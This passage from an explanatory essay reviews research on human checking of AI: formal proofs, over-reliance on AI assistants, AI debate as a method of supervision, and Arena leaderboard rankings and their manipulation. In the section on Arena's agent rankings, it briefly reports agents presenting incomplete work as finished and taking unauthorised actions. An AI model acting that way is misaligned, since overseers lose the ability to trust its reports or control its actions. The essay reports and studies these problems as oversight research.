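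People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because small conventions can change its meaning. In Lean, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 also gives zero if both are natural numbers. These conventions are convenient, but because of them a statement copied carelessly from a textbook may turn out to be false, or true for a trivial reason. If a trivial proof exists, an AI system that searches for any valid proof is quite likely to find it.

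The original question can also be ambiguous. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, produced a formal proof for problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. The proof was valid, but mathematicians soon noticed that it settled an easier version than Erdős and his co-authors had posed in an earlier paper. No proof assistant could have detected this, because the difference lay in what Erdős had meant to ask.

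Checking a statement usually takes much less time than checking its proof, since a three-line theorem can have a 300-page proof. It takes longer when the statement relies on long chains of new definitions, each of which could contain a mistake. Mathematicians also have to decide whether a result is interesting, whether it is new and who deserves credit. If AI systems produce thousands of correct theorems a week, mathematicians will not have time to read most of them.

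Programmers can prove things about software the same way, with the same risk that a formal statement may not mean what readers think it means. Latchkey's maker might publish a formal proof that version 4 encrypts every password before saving it, and a computer could confirm the proof in minutes. But if the proof defines "encrypt" as applying any function that turns one piece of text into another, a function that returns the password unchanged would qualify. The proof would be valid even though anyone who opened the file could read the passwords.

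## Laboratory experiments: people checking claims with AI help

A computer can check a formal proof, but a person still has to judge whether a security audit supports a note about Latchkey. AI can help her by finding the relevant passage, explaining it or recommending a verdict. In a laboratory experiment, researchers know the right answers, so they can measure whether she judges better with this help than either she or the AI would alone.

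### Better than people, worse than the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with AI older than today's chatbots. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The researchers measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

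The loss was 0.27 on decision tasks, where people choose between fixed options such as true and false. On creation tasks, such as writing a text, the combination gained 0.19, although there were too few results to rule out no gain. Checking a claim is a decision task, the less promising of the two types.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task alone mattered even more. The combination gained 0.46 when people were better, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help. People who know a subject well are probably also better at noticing when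 the AI is wrong.

A small example explains the pattern. Suppose an assistant gives the right verdict on 90 of 100 claims. A person who always agrees with it also gets 90 right, so she adds nothing. She can improve on it only by catching some of the other 10 without spoiling too many of the 90:

claims right = 90 + wrong verdicts she corrects − right verdicts she overrules

If she corrects five of the ten wrong verdicts but overrules eight of the right ones, she scores 87, three points below the assistant alone. Improving on a better assistant is harder. If it is right on 98 claims and she catches one of its two errors, overruling two of its correct verdicts lowers her score to 97, one point below the assistant alone.

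*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports such a loss. The researchers gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. Its original answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions, or 75%. People scored about 56% before talking to it and 71% afterwards. In 72 cases, someone answered correctly although the chatbot's original answer was wrong, but in 20 of those the chatbot had given the right answer during the conversation.

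Newer AI has not changed the average result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but it is reassuring that two almost separate sets of studies agree. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so most of these experiments can show whether people did better with AI than without it, but not whether they did better than the AI alone.

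The experiments behind these averages differ widely in their results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than the model alone, which scored 71%. They improved even on questions the model could not solve.

### Dividing the claims between people and AI

One way to keep people from deferring too much to AI is to have each judge separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which pooled human and AI answers were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. But pooling requires people to look at every case.

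Google DeepMind tested a cheaper arrangement, described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI rater checked each sentence 50 times, searching the web and reaching a verdict each time. Its most common verdict counted as its answer, and the share of usable runs that gave that verdict counted as its confidence. When confidence was above 62%, the AI's answer stood. Several people rated each of the other 280 sentences, and the majority decided.

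| Who judged the uncertain sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences | The other 1,638, judged by AI | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 92% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 71.3% | 92% | 89.3% |
| People who saw evidence the AI had found | 84.5% | 92% | 91.3% |

(The 92% is calculated from the other figures.)

People's majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, which was worse than the AI overall. People still improved the result because they judged only the sentences on which they were better than the AI. The best arrangement sent them about one sentence in seven and beat the AI alone by 3.6 percentage points.

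However, the arrangement doesn't correct the AI's confident mistakes. Of its roughly 236 errors, about 125 were in sentences that no person saw, and these made up three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best arrangement. When the AI makes the same mistake in all 50 runs, its verdict appears certain. If a forged audit of Latchkey misled the AI in every run, the claim would never reach a person who might open the password file. Checking a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show how common such mistakes are.

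The gain from showing evidence may also be somewhat overestimated. Some of the people who saw the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds and had more practice. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

### Evidence, explanations and verdicts

Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help on separate groups of raters before choosing to show evidence. The results below are individual raters' scores on the 280 uncertain sentences.

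| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly lower than with no help |

Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict led people to over-rely on the AI, accepting its answer when they should have rejected it. A verdict with only a confidence score had the same effect, even when the score indicated low confidence. The AI's conclusions were wrong about 40% of the time on these sentences, but the pages it found could still be useful.

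In an older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that others had written to be misleading. People with no help scored 59%, those who read ChatGPT's explanations scored 74%, and those who read passages from Wikipedia scored 73%. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, its readers scored only 35%, below both the 50% expected from guessing and the 49% that people with no help scored on the same claims. The explanations were right 78% of the time, so readers would have scored higher overall by accepting every one.

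People checked claims faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim compared with two and a half with the passages. In an hour, a volunteer could judge about 59 claims with explanations, getting 44 right and 15 wrong, or 24 claims with the passages, getting 17 or 18 right and six or seven wrong. Explanations may be preferable for sorting a long queue, but making fewer mistakes probably matters more when publishing a correction under somebody's post.

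People seem to want the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each reviewed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims and decided whether to use them or ask for more research. Participants most often named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used it less when the AI also gave an explanation. The documents were on the same screen, whereas in earlier research Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on linked sources 22% to 28% of the time. A tool for checking notes about Latchkey should therefore probably display the relevant paragraph of the audit beside the note instead of linking to the whole document.

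Providing fact-checking tools did not eliminate over-reliance in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), even though 87% of participants used one at least once. Some participants checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong.

### Learning when to distrust the assistant

People might learn to catch an assistant's errors if they found out when it had been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which participants learned the right answers. The typical study was a single session of 30 tasks without practice.

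In experiments with AI explanations, people working with AI outperformed the better of person or AI alone by 0.30 when they got feedback, and fell short of it by 0.31 when they did not. The gain is uncertain because it rests on only 24 results. No experiment randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants got feedback after each question, they came to accept advice 67% of the time from an assistant that had always been right, and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, so participants had not learned which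 assistant to trust.

Crowd projects differ in how much of this feedback they provide. A programmer who runs a Stack Overflow answer sees whether it works, and a prediction market trader eventually learns how the market resolved. A Community Notes rater learns only whether other people agreed with her. If an AI checker misleads most raters in the same way, their agreement will look to each of them like confirmation.

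Feedback did not make people very cautious either. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people on the fifth question 61% of the time when they felt unsure about the question. They rated its errors as about equally likely to come from honest mistakes or from instructions to mislead.

### Two AIs argue before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person picks the winner. One system might argue that an audit proves Latchkey safe, and the other might point out that the auditors examined only version 3. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare it with a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong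 one the other half.

In early results, debate helped judges when the debaters were people, but had no clear benefit when they were AI models. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could quote from a story that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing one human adviser. With AI models, they were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after hearing one adviser, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI debaters quoted much less of the story than the human debaters did.

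Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on a subject that people already had opinions about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consulting a single AI adviser. Both groups gained about 7 percentage points from debate. The sceptics also gained 5 points from the single adviser, while the mainstream judges lost more than 7.

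The single adviser is a weak comparison for debate because it was wrong half of the time by design. In the published breakdown, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right in 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 37, or about 79%, of sessions, well above the 70.1% they reached with debate. An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would match debate. Debate is therefore most attractive when nobody knows how far to trust the AI, which is the situation it was meant for. A volunteer using a tool with a good record may do better with ordinary advice than with debate.

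Stronger debaters gave a similar result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Five experiments involved 507 people in all. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have been a return to that level, and 57.6% is still a poor score for a supervisor. Combining judges' separate votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

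Debate had mixed results when a weaker AI model replaced the human judge. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, although every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

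Debate may help partly by making people less deferential. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants who first read arguments for both answers did better when the chatbot was wrong, but not clearly better overall. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters two opposing cases prevented over-reliance but did not improve their accuracy. The raters had a lot of text to read and may have ignored it. The amount of reading is a practical problem for the proposal to have one AI attack a draft Community Note while another defends it, since raters are already short of time.

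### Paid participants and known answers

Most participants in these experiments were new to the subject and were paid for an hour or two of work, whereas Wikipedia's editors choose subjects they know and may spend years on them. The experiments could therefore underestimate how much AI would help Wikipedia's editors. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants. But help that suits beginners may not suit experts. When DeepMind's raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence then made no clear difference to their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

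Short sessions also make it hard to study rare errors. If an assistant is right 98% of the time, more than half of all 30-task sessions will contain no errors. Researchers therefore use assistants that are wrong far more often, which probably keeps people more alert than they would be after months with a reliable tool.

To score the answers, researchers also need claims that experts have already settled, which rules out fresh rumours. Many of the models tested are now out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining mistakes harder to spot, and the group of claims on which people beat the AI may become too small to be worth separating out.

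None of these experiments included an organised group trying to corrupt the verdicts, but Jones and colleagues tested one trick that such a group could use. In their first experiment, an assistant gave some participants the right answer four times and then argued for a false answer to a question they felt unsure about. It persuaded 23 of 24 people.

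## Crowds as judges of AI systems

People who judge AI systems on public leaderboards ask their own questions, so unlike researchers who run laboratory experiments, they usually have no answer key. The best-known leaderboard, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. In *$100M in eight months*, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, puts the total so far at more than 82 million votes.

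### Turning votes into a ranking

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each AI model a rating and predicts votes from the difference between two ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A model rated 1,500 should therefore beat one rated 1,400 in 64% of votes.

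Software looks for the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely. If the model rated 1,400 in turn wins 64% of its votes against a third model, the third gets a rating of 1,300. The formula predicts that the first will beat the third 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. This assumes that one number can describe a model's strength, although a model may be excellent at programming and poor at Korean.

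The leading models have very close scores. In the overall ranking for the week to 22 November, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came tenth with 1,501. By the formula, the first should beat the tenth in only 54% of votes. Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503 points, give or take 9, so its true place could have been from third to tenth or lower.

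*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise found that many differences in rank are too small to distinguish from chance, and that rankings vary substantially with the kind of question. The French government runs its own leaderboard, described in *compar:IA* (2026), and advises people to treat its rankings as indicative.

### What voters reward

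Even a perfectly precise ranking would measure what people prefer, which may differ from what is correct. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let people submit their own data and compare two AI-written analyses of it. It collected 2,038 votes from 779 people, and three AI judges then compared 500 of the same pairs. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the AI judges did, and the longer report 11.3% more often. The AI judges put more emphasis on whether the results had been validated and whether the numbers were consistent.

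This doesn't prove that the AI judges were right. Charts can make a report more useful, and the person who supplied the data knows what it is for. But a reader without time to check the calculations may take a thick, well-illustrated report as a sign of careful work. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly argues that preference votes in general favour answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety.

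### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of giving large companies an advantage. Using data on 2 million votes and 243 models, they found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to Arena that its own model appeared too rarely.

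Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also simulated the advantage of publishing the best score but reported it inconsistently, giving about 100 points for testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for testing 20 in another.

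Arena replied that the simulation's figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ, and that the two copies' margins of error overlapped. It estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said even this would disappear as new votes arrived.

Both sides are partly right about the identical copies. Their margins of roughly 21 points imply a typical error of about 11, so a gap of 17 between them could easily be chance. But a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. With errors this large, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. More votes per copy would reduce the advantage, which may be why Arena's estimate is lower. But even 11 points would have lifted the seventh-placed model in November 2026 to third.

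Companies normally test versions that differ, and Arena argues that it is good to help them find the best one. That is reasonable if the version that wins votes is also better outside Arena, but Singh and colleagues doubt that it always is. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. Arena objected, fairly, that this test consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI judge, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the test and Arena's own ranking.

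Access to the data was very uneven. Google and OpenAI together received an estimated 39.6% of it, while 83 models with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) shared 29.7%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any company may test models privately if Arena has capacity.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, limit private testing, retire different kinds of model at equal rates, select models more fairly and list the ones it retires. Arena now publishes a list of retired models and treats a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). But companies may still test several versions and receive the results in private, so Arena has reduced the effect of lucky scores without ending selective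 publication.

### Rigged votes

Outsiders could also try to distort the ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, added simulated dishonest votes to 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds could be enough to move a model up. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) puts the number at about a thousand. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, report that people can also influence the ranking through the questions they ask and the models they enter. In their tests on 55 models, each method raised some models by up to 15 to 20 places, and a combination raised one by up to 45.

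All three studies used stored votes, so they show that the ranking formula is vulnerable, not that anyone has exploited it. A real manipulator would also have to get past Arena's defences, which include limits on how fast people can vote and checks for automated accounts. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that, since September 2025, the site has also removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Like Community Notes' rules for choosing raters, this could exclude some honest people with uncommon tastes.

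*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that a smaller set of expert judgements was substantially more robust than a larger crowdsourced set, so a larger crowd isn't necessarily safer.

### Paying for the leaderboard

Arena has had little trouble attracting voters, probably because people come to use the models and a vote takes one click. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons tended to favour the answer on the left, and to favour models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena therefore adjusts its ratings for both tendencies.

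Arena earns its money from AI developers and other companies that buy detailed evaluations, so it depends on some of the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this income had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. Singh and colleagues accused Arena of giving companies unequal access, not of faking scores, but it may well give more attention to a paying customer's complaint than to a volunteer's.

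Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing a program. It records whether users click "approve", complain or make corrections, and whether the agent's commands fail, instead of asking people to compare two results. In one week the agents wrote 40.3 million lines of code. That is about 1,000 lines per coding session, and few users are likely to read that much in full. Arena noticed that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished. A user who misses this may approve the work, which will raise the agent's score.

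In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which tracks failures of this kind along with unauthorised actions and false attribution. That month it also replaced its simple rules for detecting failed commands with an AI judge, because the rules had flagged correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. The AI judge is probably more accurate, but part of the ranking now depends on one AI system's assessment of another.

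### When paid raters ask a chatbot

Arena disclosed its use of an AI judge, but paid raters may use one without saying so. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. From keystrokes and the submitted text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a larger follow-up, the figure was about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making text harder to copy cut this roughly in half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another.

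That resemblance matters more when people are supposed to be independent judges. Suppose 100 raters assess an answer, and each would be right 65% of the time alone. If 40 of them adopt the same chatbot's verdict and it is wrong, about 39 of the other 60 will judge correctly, but the majority will be wrong by about 61 votes to 39. The chatbot may even be one of the models they are judging.

The experiments involved writing summaries, so the share of raters who ask a chatbot for its opinion could be quite different. That share would be harder to measure, because a rating is often a single click and leaves no text to examine. Volunteers who vote on their own questions have much less reason to ask a chatbot than paid raters, who have a reason to save time on each task.

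### Forethought's proposals

In December 2025, Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, proposed several tools in which AI would openly do more of the checking. One tool in its *Design Sketches* (2025) would add something like Community Notes to any web page. AI would write the notes, and a second AI system would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find each one helpful. A note could then appear before anyone had rated it, and readers' actual reactions would be used to check the predictions.

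Forethought estimates that covering one tweet would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. But this pays only for the AI's work. Purnell's figures on ratings imply that each successful AI note on Community Notes also takes about 7.6 hours of volunteers' time. Forethought's design could save much of that time, but it would then use an AI's predictions of approval to choose which notes readers see first.

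Another tool would track how reliable public figures and organisations have been. It would collect their past statements, separate factual claims from predictions and promises, and score each kind. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how many statements the tool examined and how thoroughly. Someone could protect a good score by saying only obvious things or deleting failed predictions, so Forethought proposes also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It suggests letting users choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. That would make the tool acceptable to more people, but two readers could then get opposite ratings of the same politician.

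A third tool would trace a claim back through its citations to the original evidence. If three newspapers report that Latchkey stores passwords unencrypted, and all three rely on the same blog post, the tool would show readers that there is only one source. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that errors can accumulate as AI systems build on their own results. If a chain has five links and the tool judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will judge all five correctly only about 77% of the time.

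Forethought considers adoption and trust harder problems than technology or cost. The tools would be most valuable if many people used them, but most people won't care enough to look for them. Unreliable sources would also have good reason to attack the ratings or create rival ones. Arbital's history supports the first worry, since nearly everyone its founders asked liked the idea but few went on to write for it. Forethought suggests building the tools into existing platforms or offering them to experts whose conclusions reach the public. Building them into platforms would bring in users quickly, but the platform's owner could gain the kind of influence over the tools that X now has over Community Notes.

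### How overseeing AI differs from editing Wikipedia

Ordinary people may not be able to supervise AI the way they run crowd projects, because they may have nothing to look up. A Wikipedia editor who doubts a sentence can open the source, often without being an expert on the subject. But if an AI system predicts that a new technology will be safe to release, no document can confirm this yet, and waiting to find out could be disastrous. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) points out that it is easier to measure whether an AI system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. A crowd of supervisors could therefore end up rewarding persuasion, as Arena's voters may reward charts.

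Vandals are also mostly less able than the editors who stop them. An obscenity in the article on France takes a second to recognise, and even ClueBot NG's simple predecessors caught some vandalism. But an AI system may know far more than its judges, and the laboratory experiments suggest that people contribute less as their assistant improves. The capture of Croatian Wikipedia may be a closer comparison, because the administrators who distorted its articles knew the rules and the subject well. However, they wanted to mislead readers, while many AI errors are mistakes that nobody has tried to hide.

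Human contributors also differ from one another, so one editor often notices what another has missed. Copies of a model can repeat the same mistake in many private conversations, where no user sees what happened to the others. But this uniformity also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in 10,000. A million conversations will contain about 100 examples, so the developer will probably hear of the flaw even if only 1% of affected users report it. One update could then correct every copy, whereas nobody can correct the habits of every careless Wikipedia editor at once.

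Mistakes by AI agents can also be harder to undo than mistakes on Wikipedia. Wikipedia can publish first and check later because editors can restore the earlier version of an article in seconds. There is no such easy remedy after an AI agent transfers money or sends a confidential file to a stranger. Somebody has to check such actions beforehand, as Nupedia did with its articles, so reviewers must be available when the agent is ready to act.

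### When checking is easier than producing

The best reason for optimism is that people can often check work they could not have done themselves. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A user can run a program she couldn't have written, and a computer can check a formal proof. If one member of a crowd finds an error and can demonstrate it, the others only need to follow the demonstration.

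This works better for exposing errors than for ruling them out. One readable password in Latchkey's file proves that version 4 doesn't always encrypt passwords, but a thousand encrypted ones don't prove that it always does. A 1,000-line program can pass every test its user thinks of and still fail on a case she didn't consider.

Supervisors can judge AI systems better if they require work that is easy to check, as Wikipedia's verifiability policy already requires of human editors. A similar rule for AI might require a quotation from the source beside each factual claim and a test that anyone can run with each program. Supervisors would then have to reject some correct answers, just as Wikipedia rejects a correct claim from a programmer who has read a password file herself but has no published source for it.
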